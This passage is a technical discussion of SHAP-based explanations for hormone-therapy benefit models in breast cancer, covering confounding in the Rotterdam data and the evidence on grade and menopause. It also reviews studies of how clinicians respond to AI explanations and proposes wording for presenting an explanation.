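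For menopausal status, the pooled analysis gives only indirect evidence. The group asked the trials for this information but did not include it in its subgroup figures, so age has to stand in for it. Women aged 55 to 69, most of whom would be post-menopausal, had a slightly larger relative benefit than women under 45. This is the direction of the BITES claim. But the smallest benefit was in women aged 45 to 54, with a rate ratio of 0.72, and a simple change at menopause would have put them between the other two groups. (The group describes the age trend as not significant, although its own figure gives p = 0.02.)

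Chemotherapy could explain some of the age difference. Of the ER-positive women under 45, 79% were in chemotherapy trials, compared with 24% of those aged 55 to 69, and tamoxifen had a somewhat smaller relative effect in trials with chemotherapy. All the German patients had chemotherapy, so the most relevant comparison would be between age groups within the chemotherapy trials, but the published figures do not include it.

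Differences in when cancers recur complicate all these comparisons. Tamoxifen's relative effect fades over time, so a subgroup whose cancers tend to recur early will have a more favourable average rate ratio than one whose cancers recur late, even if the drug works equally well in both at any given time.

The trials give much clearer evidence on whether to withhold treatment. Among 3,772 women with ER-positive cancer in the lymph nodes who, like the German patients, had chemotherapy, adding tamoxifen reduced ten-year recurrence from 48.1% to 36.1%. Recurrence fell substantially in every age group and in both grade groups. So for patients with ER-positive tumours, neither having a grade 3 tumour nor being pre-menopausal is a reason to expect no benefit.

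Later analyses of single trials have again raised the possibility that tamoxifen's benefit depends on tumour grade. According to the medical news site the limbic, Swedish researchers who followed 565 post-menopausal women with ER-positive cancer found that tamoxifen worked best against larger, less aggressive tumours. This agrees with the Stockholm reanalysis that Schrod and colleagues cite, and the two studies may overlap.

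*Mitotic count can predict tamoxifen benefit in postmenopausal breast cancer patients* uses 563 ER-positive tumours from a Dutch trial. Mitotic count, a measure of how many cells are dividing, is one component of grade. The overall hazard ratio was 0.54 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83), so the standard error of its logarithm is about 0.21. If the patients were split into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the two log hazard ratios would be about twice that. The hazard ratios would then have to differ by a factor of about 2.3 for the interaction to be significant, so any significant interaction in a sample of this size is likely to be overestimated. The Dutch trial was also part of the trialists' pooled data, so it is not an independent check on their result.

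## Why attributions do not establish a causal mechanism

Even if further trials confirmed that hormone therapy helps less against grade 3 tumours, that wouldn't show that high grade makes a tumour resist the treatment. People make three different claims about a pattern like the one in the BITES plots, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model uses grade | Changing only the grade in a patient's record changes the model's prediction |
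| Hormone therapy works differently at different grades | Comparable treated and untreated patients at each grade, and enough of them to measure the difference |
| The biology behind high grade causes the difference | Evidence that changing this biology would change the response to treatment |

SHAP values are direct evidence only that the model uses grade. That would be just as true of a model trained on invented patients.

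### Unconfoundedness and overlap in the Rotterdam data

To say anything about how the treatment works in patients, an analyst of non-randomised data has to make two assumptions, which Schrod and colleagues state in their preprint. In the notation used earlier, with $w = 1$ for treated patients, they are

$$(T(0), T(1)) \perp w \mid x, \qquad 0 < P(w = 1 \mid x) < 1$$

The left-hand condition, unconfoundedness, requires that among patients with the same recorded features, who got the treatment is unrelated to how long they would stay event-free with or without it. The preprint describes this as the features not influencing both treatment and outcome, but the formula is less strict. It allows age, for example, to influence both as long as the model includes age. The right-hand condition, overlap, requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

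*Standardised survival probabilities* (Syriopoulou, Wästerlid and colleagues, 2022) measured the confounding in the Rotterdam data. Treated patients had 1.33 times the hazard of untreated patients, but the ratio was 0.76 after adjustment for age, lymph nodes, progesterone receptors, grade and tumour size. BITES does not include tumour size, although 18% of treated patients and 9% of untreated patients in the full tumour bank had tumours larger than 50 mm.

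Treated and untreated patients overlap poorly at younger ages. The treated patients had a median age of 62, and three quarters of them were at least 57. If all patients aged 57 or over were post-menopausal, at most about 85 of the 628 pre-menopausal patients with affected lymph nodes (14%) had hormone therapy, compared with at least 28% of the post-menopausal ones. The true number is probably well below 85, because many women reach menopause before 57. The treated branch of BITES therefore extrapolates for many of the 290 pre-menopausal German patients in its SHAP plot, especially the youngest.

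The most serious gap concerns chemotherapy. Schrod and colleagues assume that all the treated patients had it, but hardly any did, and as described earlier, fewer than half of the untreated patients had it. *Cathepsin-D in primary breast cancer* (Foekens, Look and colleagues, 1999) reports that only 23 of the 206 patients who had hormone therapy also had chemotherapy. The public data are similar. *Deep learning for the change-point Cox model with current status data* reports that 19.45% of the 2,982 patients, or 580, had chemotherapy. Wang and colleagues counted 552 untreated patients who had it, which leaves at most 28 of the 339 patients in the treated arm. The Rotterdam data therefore contain hardly anyone who had the combination that BITES is supposed to recommend.

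The missing chemotherapy column could produce the menopause pattern by itself. Standard practice at the time was to give chemotherapy to pre-menopausal patients with affected nodes and tamoxifen to post-menopausal ones. Suppose that, among patients without hormone therapy, 80% of pre-menopausal and 18% of post-menopausal patients had chemotherapy, which roughly matches the total of 552. If chemotherapy lowers the hazard by 30%, menopause would seem to raise the log hazard by about 0.22 in the untreated branch, only because fewer post-menopausal patients had chemotherapy. Hardly anyone in the treated branch had chemotherapy, so this difference would almost disappear there. Menopause would therefore look much more harmful without hormone therapy than with it, even if hormone therapy worked equally well for everyone.

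### Randomising the treatment does not randomise grade

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated patients within each tumour grade are comparable, and the trial can measure how the treatment effect differs between grades. But a tumour's grade cannot be randomised. Patients with grade 3 tumours differ from other patients in many ways, and any of these differences could explain why the treatment works differently for them.

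Suppose that the effect of tamoxifen depends only on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, with the pooled trials' rate ratios of 0.62 for tumours that have them and 0.97 for tumours that do not. Suppose also that 90% of lower-grade tumours and 60% of grade 3 tumours have the receptors. The average hazard ratio would then be about 0.65 for lower-grade tumours and 0.74 for grade 3 tumours, and a large enough trial would correctly find that tamoxifen works less well against grade 3 tumours. Yet grade would have no influence on the response, and a patient with a receptor-positive grade 3 tumour would benefit as much as any other patient with a receptor-positive tumour.

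A related mistake is to read every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect. Epidemiologists call it the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table of a paper often lists all the adjusted coefficients. The Cox model that Royston and Altman fitted to the Rotterdam data is a convenient example (they meant it for prognosis and made no causal claims). Its coefficient for hormone therapy is −0.35, a hazard ratio of 0.70. Suppose that the other features in the model are exactly the ones needed to make treated and untreated patients comparable. Then 0.70 estimates the effect of the therapy, but the other coefficients still don't estimate the effects of their features:

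- The coefficient for tumours larger than 50 mm is 0.31. Large tumours do some of their harm by spreading to the lymph nodes, and the model also includes the number of affected nodes, so 0.31 leaves that harm out.
- An unrecorded mutation could make tumours both larger and deadlier. If doctors chose treatments without knowing about it, adjusting for size would keep it from distorting the treatment effect, but it would inflate the coefficient for size.
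- The coefficient for menopause is 0.46, a hazard ratio of 1.58. Because the model adjusts for age, this compares pre- and post-menopausal women of the same age, who are mostly in their late forties and early fifties.

SHAP values have the same problem, because in a model without interactions a waterfall plot only rescales the coefficients in the table.

### Rival explanations of the grade pattern

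Grade could be standing in for oestrogen receptors, as in the example above. BITES includes the receptor level, so grade would only pick up what the measurement misses. Foekens and colleagues describe two laboratory methods for measuring receptors in tumour extracts. The average level was 165 in the Rotterdam data but 96 in the German data, which Royston and Altman think may be due to differences in measurement. If the test misclassified 10% of tumours, with the same proportions as in the example, grade would change the hazard ratio by less than 3% among tumours that test positive and by about 17% among those that test negative. Measurement error of this size could contribute to the pattern, but it's too small to explain attributions of up to 0.5.

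Chemotherapy could also be part of the explanation. About 46% of the untreated arm received it, compared with at most 8% of the treated arm. If chemotherapy works better against fast-dividing tumours, it would make high grade look less harmful in the untreated arm. For example, if its hazard ratio were 0.6 in grade 3 tumours and 0.8 in grade 2 tumours, the apparent effect of grade would differ between the arms by about 0.11 on the log-hazard scale.

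Doctors may also have selected patients for treatment differently depending on tumour grade. For example, among patients with grade 3 tumours, they may have given hormone therapy mainly to those too frail for chemotherapy. The treated grade 3 group would then have a poor prognosis for reasons not recorded in the data.

Chance could well explain the difference in the effect of grade between the arms, because the treated arm has so few patients with lower grades. Syriopoulou and colleagues count 280 treated patients with grade 3 tumours and only 59 with grade 2. If 62% of the treated patients had an event, the standard error of the grade coefficient in that arm is about 0.18, and the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 0.20. Chance alone could therefore make the grade coefficients differ by 0.39 in either direction, even in a simple Cox model.

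The grade column is doubtful. Foekens and colleagues sorted tumours into "well/moderate" and "poor", so "grade 2" in the public Rotterdam file may include grade 1 tumours, which the German data list separately. Grade was also missing for 24% of their patients, while the public file has a grade for every patient. Somebody must have filled in the missing grades, unless the two groups of patients differ more than their shared origin suggests.

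Krzykalla, Saadati and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in non-randomized data*, provide the most direct test. Unlike users of the public file, they knew which of the 720 German patients the trial had randomised to tamoxifen or no tamoxifen. Among those patients, grade predicted recurrence or death within two years, but it showed no significant interaction with treatment. Their tree-based method, which splits patients into groups only where the treatment effect differs, found no predictive features either. (They excluded 100 patients whom the trial had randomised only for chemotherapy. The paper calls these patients post-menopausal, but its own account of the protocol implies that they were pre-menopausal.)

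This result is only weak evidence against the BITES claim about grade. Reducing survival to a two-year yes-or-no outcome left 179 events in the whole trial, and perhaps 90 among the patients randomised to tamoxifen or no tamoxifen. With so few events, the treatment effects at high and lower grades would have to differ by a factor of about 2.6 for the difference to reach significance. In the patients who had chosen their own treatment, the same regression did show a significant interaction between tamoxifen and progesterone receptors, but either selection or chance could have produced it.

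In one simulation, Krzykalla and colleagues removed the feature that changed the treatment effect and kept another that was correlated with it. The method then identified the correlated feature, though often only weakly. Grade could likewise appear in an analysis without itself changing the treatment effect, because it is correlated with a feature that does.

Analysts with the public data could check several of these explanations:

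| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Grade stands in for oestrogen receptors | See whether the pattern remains among tumours with clearly high receptor levels |
| Missing chemotherapy column | Add chemotherapy as a feature and refit |
| Selection of patients | Add tumour size, then calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the pattern |
| Chance | Refit to bootstrap samples and count how often the difference between the arms changes sign |
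| Inconsistent grading | Leave out the German patients with grade 1 tumours, whose grade never appears in the training data |

### A breast surgery model that used relapse status

*Explainable machine learning to compare the overall survival status between patients receiving* (Asfaw and Tegaw, 2025) uses SHAP values to compare two operations for breast cancer. It takes 2,509 patients from METABRIC, a public breast cancer dataset, and trains one model on patients who had a mastectomy and another on patients who had breast-conserving surgery. Each model predicts whether a patient was alive at the last follow-up. In the waterfall plots, relapse-free status had the largest SHAP value, at +0.88 for the mastectomy patient and +1.04 for the patient who had breast-conserving surgery.

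Nobody knows at the time of surgery whether the cancer will come back, so a model that uses relapse as an input can't help anyone choose an operation. Including relapse also hides the benefit of an operation that prevents it. Suppose that 20% of patients relapse after operation A and 40% after operation B, and that 80% of patients who relapse die, compared with 20% of those who don't. Overall, 32% die after operation A and 44% after operation B. But patients who relapse die at the same rate after either operation, and so do patients who don't relapse, so a model that includes relapse would show no difference between the operations.

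Asfaw and Tegaw nevertheless read the plots as treatment guidance. They suggest that breast-conserving surgery could be more appropriate for younger patients with favourable molecular subtypes, because age had opposite effects in the two models. But neither model predicts how a patient would have done after the other operation. They also treat the outputs of 3.73 for breast-conserving surgery and 1.21 for mastectomy as evidence for the former, the misreading of $f(x)$ described earlier.

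Another large attribution points to a problem with the data. Having the tumour in the right breast contributed +0.73 to the mastectomy patient's prediction, which Asfaw and Tegaw link to anatomical or biological differences. A simpler explanation is their handling of missing data. Survival status was missing for 528 patients and tumour side for 639, and they filled gaps in such columns with the most common value. Their training data contain 1,330 deceased and 677 living patients, 80% of the whole dataset, so they must include patients with unknown survival, presumably counted as deceased. Many other columns had 529 missing values, so the patients missing survival status and those missing tumour side were probably mostly the same people. If left-sided tumours were more common, as they usually are, the model was trained on several hundred incomplete records labelled "left" and "deceased", which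 would make right-sided tumours seem to have a better prognosis.

### What attributions are good for

The surgery study is also a good argument for making SHAP plots. The mastectomy model's test accuracy of 86% does not reveal that anything is wrong, but the plots rank relapse status first and the side of the tumour close behind. A reader who asks when each feature becomes known, and whether it could plausibly matter this much, can find both problems in a few minutes. The study group a patient was enrolled in also had a large attribution (+0.53 for the mastectomy patient), possibly because some groups had shorter follow-up, which would leave more of their patients alive at the last contact.

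SHAP values describe only the model, which is enough when the analyst wants to check the model itself. However, this check covers only the columns that the model has, so no SHAP plot of BITES could have revealed that chemotherapy data were missing.

Attributions can also suggest hypotheses, and computing them costs almost nothing compared with running a trial. Schrod and colleagues use the phrase "strong hints", but "hints" alone would be reasonable. Such a hint is a reason to test grade in randomised patients.

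### Causal Shapley values and the graph they need

Some versions of SHAP take causal relationships between features into account. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it influences. When a feature becomes known, the method sets it to the patient's value as if by intervention:

$$v(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

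When a feature in a causal graph is changed, features further along the arrows change in response, while those further back stay the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features.

Suppose a model uses only menopausal status and adds 0.6 to the score of post-menopausal patients. As in an earlier example, half of the reference patients are older and post-menopausal, and the rest are younger and pre-menopausal. If the causal graph has an arrow from age to menopausal status, setting age to "older" also makes the patient post-menopausal. Age and menopausal status then each get +0.15 for an older, post-menopausal patient, although the model never uses age. With the same model and data but a graph in which an unrecorded factor influences both features,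 setting age does not change menopausal status, so age gets 0 and menopausal status gets +0.3.

The analyst therefore has to supply the causal knowledge. An arrow from age to menopause in the causal graph is uncontroversial, but it is less clear how to connect grade, receptor status and the number of affected lymph nodes. Michiels and colleagues tested causal Shapley values and their own faster method on simulated data with known causal effects, and both ranked features well. But both used the correct graph, so the test doesn't show how they perform when the graph is wrong.

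Even with the correct causal graph, causal Shapley values still explain the fitted model $f$. They describe how its prediction would change if somebody changed a feature and the features it affects changed as a result. If the treated branch of BITES has learned a false effect of grade, causal Shapley values will include that effect.

### ConfoundingSHAP

ConfoundingSHAP, the method by Brockschmidt and colleagues, uses Shapley values to find out which recorded features make treated and untreated patients incomparable. For each set of features $S$, it calculates the bias that remains when the analyst adjusts only for those features:

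$$b_S = \delta_S - \tau_S$$

Here $\delta_S$ is the observed difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients who share the features in $S$, and $\tau_S$ is the average treatment effect for the same patients, adjusted for all recorded features. The method divides the total bias of the unadjusted comparison among the features.

A SHAP analysis of the treatment effect can miss a confounder completely. Suppose half of all patients have many affected lymph nodes. Without treatment, 50% of these patients survive five years, compared with 80% of the others. Treatment raises five-year survival by 5 percentage points in both groups. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with many affected nodes and 20% of the others.

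| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many affected nodes | 55% | 50% | +5 points |
| Few affected nodes | 85% | 80% | +5 points |
| Everyone, unadjusted | 61% | 74% | −13 points |

The treatment effect is +5 points for everyone, so lymph nodes get a SHAP value of zero in an explanation of that effect. An analyst who therefore left lymph nodes out of the analysis would estimate an effect of −13 points and wrongly conclude that the treatment reduces survival. ConfoundingSHAP would attribute the entire bias of −13 − 5 = −18 points to lymph nodes.

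ConfoundingSHAP treats the effect estimated after adjusting for all recorded features as the true effect. If chemotherapy was not recorded, the method can't attribute any bias to it and treats the remaining bias as part of the true effect. A feature with a value of zero can still contribute to bias because, as Brockschmidt and colleagues point out, its contributions can cancel out across different sets of other features.

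### Evidence for a mechanism

Tamoxifen's dependence on oestrogen receptors is an example of a well-supported mechanism, because the drug's known action agrees with the difference in benefit between patients. Tamoxifen acts on the receptor, so one would expect it to do little for tumours that lack it, and the pooled randomised trials found that it did little for them.

There is no comparable evidence for grade yet. Such evidence would first require a consistent interaction between grade and treatment in several randomised trials, with pathologists grading all tumours by one protocol and without knowing the treatment or outcome. The interaction should also persist among tumours with similar receptor levels.

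The next step would be to test the cells' appearance and their rate of division separately to see which component of grade matters. If fast division seemed responsible, researchers could speed up or slow down division in receptor-positive cancer cells in the laboratory and see whether their response to tamoxifen changes. Doctors could also give patients tamoxifen for a few weeks before surgery and compare tumour samples taken before and after. If the drug slowed division in high-grade, receptor-positive tumours as much as in lower-grade ones, resistance due to high grade would become a less likely explanation.

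## How clinicians respond and how to word an explanation

An accurate explanation of a model can still do harm if it makes clinicians more willing to follow bad advice. Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians who were ordering blood, treating sepsis, choosing antidepressants or judging who needed a hospital bed. None of the studies below tested explanations of predicted survival under two treatments, so they are only indirect evidence about models like BITES.

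### Do explanations make clinicians accept advice?

The study closest to this topic is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025). It involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They decided on a written case, saw the system's advice and then decided again. Every clinician saw the advice in three formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

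The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{initial decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial decision}}$$

A clinician who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If a surgeon first orders two units of blood, the system advises six, and the surgeon changes the order to four, the score is 0.5.

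| Format | Average weight of advice (approximate) | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 60.3 |
| Result and SHAP values | 0.61 | 68.5 |
| Result, SHAP values and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 72.7 |

Adding the clinical interpretation raised acceptance about as much as adding the SHAP values had. The interpretation always appeared with SHAP values, so the study can't show whether the interpretation alone would have worked as well. The effect varied between departments. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the full explanation. Among surgeons it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance.

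Weight of advice measures how far clinicians move toward the advice, not whether the advice is right, so a persuasive explanation of wrong advice gets a high score. If the surgeon's patient needed only two units, moving from two to four was a mistake, but the weight of advice would still be 0.5.

Explanations do not always make clinicians more likely to accept a recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For each case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a simple display of the most important features. Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average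 of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 with one. For the blood pressure drug, the shift was the same with and without an explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may have already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or that the explanation may have been too basic. Some doctors commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is a poor way to measure its effect on their decisions.

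Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation, which compared parts of the image with earlier images, reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it, and the researchers could not predict which ones from anything they had recorded beforehand. On average, the clinicians became slightly more confident.

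### Explanations of wrong advice

One argument for explanations is that they help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. The evidence for this is weak.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with it, and a third of the advice was deliberately wrong. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

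| Advice | Explanation | Average score of the clinician's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.357 |
| Correct | None | 0.394 |
| Correct | Features from the patient's history | 0.397 |
| Wrong | None | 0.298 |
| Wrong | Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.327 |
| Wrong | Features from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Clinicians made the worst choices when wrong advice came with an explanation based on the patient's features, the kind most like SHAP. They scored 0.262, significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored without any advice. They scored 0.298 when wrong advice came without an explanation, and Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between that score and 0.262. So the experiment shows that wrong advice with this kind of explanation made choices worse, but not that the explanation added to the harm. There is no sign that the explanation helped clinicians detect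 the error.

They also told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one system. Clinicians who use the same tool for months might do better.

In another experiment, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while treating six simulated patients with sepsis (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). The physicians worked in a room with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse. A screen showed an AI's suggested doses with four explanations, one of which ranked the most important features. The suggested doses were dangerous for two of the six patients.

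The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers say they had too few physicians to detect a difference, so the physicians may still have paid some extra attention to the explanations. The researchers also showed the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, which gave physicians little reason to look for the error there.

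Physicians still caught most of the unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 38 physicians in this experiment, including those without usable eye recordings. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion are included, they would have stopped or questioned 92% of the unsafe ones.

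This is reassuring only for errors that a physician can recognise. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and the physicians had already examined the patient and chosen a dose themselves. A wrong recommendation about hormone therapy would not stand out, because both options are ordinary treatments and the consequences take years to appear.

Clinicians seem to miss less obvious errors more often. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians each judged ten predictions of whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, yet they agreed with 86% on average. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with 72% of the wrong ones.

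Clinicians in that study preferred SHAP to the other two explanation methods. They saw all three for every case, with no unexplained cases for comparison, so the high agreement can't be attributed to SHAP. A prediction counted as "wrong" simply if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

### What clinicians take from a SHAP plot

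The interviews in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* show that clinicians can like SHAP without fully understanding it. Two researchers showed 15 German cardiovascular staff (twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) three kinds of explanation for one patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could take in the bars and colours quickly. But even after a brief introduction to each explanation, seven were unsure what some part of the SHAP explanation meant, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

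Some of the favourable comments are more worrying than the confused ones. When interviewers asked what the explanation showed about the prediction's accuracy, nine participants answered positively about SHAP. A SHAP plot doesn't show accuracy, because its bars add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is correct. One cardiologist also said they would consider the plot when choosing medication doses, although it only describes how the model calculated a risk.

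Participants recognised this danger more readily in another format, which listed changes in laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk. One was a higher haemoglobin level, which a cardiologist warned might prompt somebody to give an inappropriate blood transfusion. A SHAP bar that shows low haemoglobin raising the risk could lead to the same mistake.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. The participants were not much concerned when two methods explained the same prediction differently, provided that the prediction was accurate, though in practice nobody knows at the time whether it is.

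According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, health professionals preferred to see risks as whole-number percentages and found decimals and negative values confusing. SHAP values for a log-hazard score usually include both.

### A different task: diagnosing skin disease

The largest of these studies concerned diagnosis from photographs, not treatment or survival, and did not use SHAP. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation: a heat map on the image, similar images, and text written by a large language model. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

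In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether a mole was a melanoma. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw the AI's answer.

| Format | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. When it was right, people trusted written explanations more than visual ones, most noticeably when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. This matters for treatment recommendations too, because patients may read them without a clinician present.

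In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease, a much harder task. Without AI, their first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and generally resisted wrong explanations. But they deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

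### A procedure for presenting an explanation

None of the studies above compared complete ways of presenting a treatment explanation, so the procedure below combines their results with what the SHAP values can mean.

1. Ask for the clinician's own choice first, and show the model's output afterwards. The skin disease study supports this order, and it also leaves a record of whether the model changed the decision.
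2. Show the predicted outcome under each treatment. Name the event and the time, and use whole numbers, such as patients out of 100. *Artificial intelligence and big data for precision regenerative medicine in knee osteoarthritis* likewise recommends showing the probability of a response to each treatment instead of a bare yes or no.
3. Give the difference between the treatments and its uncertainty. The interval for the difference matters most, because the intervals for the two outcomes can overlap even when the model consistently predicts a benefit. If few patients like this one received one of the treatments, say so here.
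4. Name the features that move the difference. Start from the average benefit and mention only the two or three features that make this patient's benefit larger or smaller. Put the SHAP values themselves on a second screen for anyone who wants them, with their units.
5. Describe the reference population, since "larger than average" means nothing until the reader knows whose average it is.
6. State what the explanation does not show. At a minimum, this covers causes, important information that the data lack, and outcomes that the model does not predict.

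Separate plots for each treatment do not belong on the first screen, because they don't show whether the treatment helps.

### A poor and a better version

Take the post-menopausal patient with a grade 3 tumour from the two-arm example, where the treated score starts at −0.5 and both arms share a baseline. A poor explanation might read:

> Hormone therapy is recommended. With therapy, the main factors are grade 3 (+0.25) and post-menopausal status (+0.05). Without therapy, they are post-menopausal status (+0.30) and grade 3 (+0.10). Hormone therapy counteracts the effect of menopause, but high grade makes this tumour resistant.

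All four numbers are correct, but the clinician can't tell from them how much the therapy is predicted to help. They have no units, and a reader could mistake +0.25 for a 25% risk or a point in favour of treatment. The last sentence presents a pattern in the model as a biological claim. It also suggests that this patient would benefit less than most, although the model predicts a larger benefit than average.

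A better version would be:

> Of 100 patients like this one, the model predicts that 78 would be alive without a recurrence after five years with hormone therapy, and 61 without it. That is 17 more with therapy, though allowing for chance, the figure could be from 3 to 26 more. In the comparison group, where half the patients are post-menopausal and half have a grade 3 tumour, the average predicted benefit is 12 more per 100. This patient's predicted benefit is larger mainly because the patient is post-menopausal. The grade 3 tumour makes it slightly smaller, as the model predicts about 20 more for similar patients with a lower-grade tumour. These figures come from patterns in past patients' records. They do not show that menopause or tumour grade changes how the drug works, and they could be wrong if treated and untreated patients differed in ways that nobody recorded. They do not cover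 side effects or how long patients live after a recurrence.

The range from 3 to 26 is an illustration, because the example isn't based on data. It assumes a standard error of 0.3 for the patient's log hazard ratio and treats the 61 as exact. A real analysis would calculate the range by refitting the model to bootstrap samples, which would also account for the uncertainty in the 61. Neither calculation covers bias from unrecorded differences, so the last paragraph of the explanation has to mention that bias.

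The better version leaves out the SHAP values for the difference, which are +6.6 points for menopausal status and −1.3 points for grade. Rounding them would give 12 + 7 − 1 = 18 instead of 17, which would confuse a careful reader. The comparison with lower-grade tumours is easier to understand. Its gap is about 3 patients, not 1.3, because it excludes reference patients with grade 3 tumours. The better version says "similar patients with a lower-grade tumour" because "if the tumour were lower grade" would sound like a claim about cause.

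The same format can show that the model has little to say. For a pre-menopausal patient with a grade 3 tumour, the example predicts 76 patients out of 100 without therapy and 80 with it. With the same standard error, the difference could be anything from 9 fewer to 12 more. The explanation should then say:

> The model cannot tell whether hormone therapy would help or harm patients like this one.

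A model that reported only the better prediction would recommend therapy for both patients, without showing the clinician that the second recommendation is little more than a guess. The pooled tamoxifen trials would be a much better guide for a tumour with oestrogen receptors.

### Testing the wording

The wording above follows from the evidence, but nobody has tested it on clinicians. A useful test would compare at least three groups of cases: those with no advice, those with only the two predictions, and those with the predictions and the explanation. Without the predictions-only group, researchers could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Some of the advice has to be wrong, preferably in ways that are hard to notice.

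The main outcome to measure should be the quality of clinicians' decisions. Nicolson and colleagues offer a good way to score them. They count reliance as appropriate when a clinician follows a model whose estimate is better than the clinician's own, or does not follow one whose estimate is worse. Following a worse estimate is over-reliance, and not following a better one is under-reliance.

This requires a correct answer to compare with, so researchers could use simulated patients, whose outcomes under both treatments are known. They should also ask clinicians a few questions about the explanation, such as whether the therapy is predicted to help this patient and whether the tumour's grade has been shown to cause resistance. A clinician who reads the better version correctly would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

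### What US and EU rules require

Neither US nor EU law specifically requires SHAP values. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of several conditions is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In the EU, software that recommends treatments is generally a medical device, and the AI Act classes most AI of this kind as high-risk. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't specify a method. Bergomi and colleagues overstate this requirement when they write that the Act will require every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical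 devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so developers need to check which date now applies.
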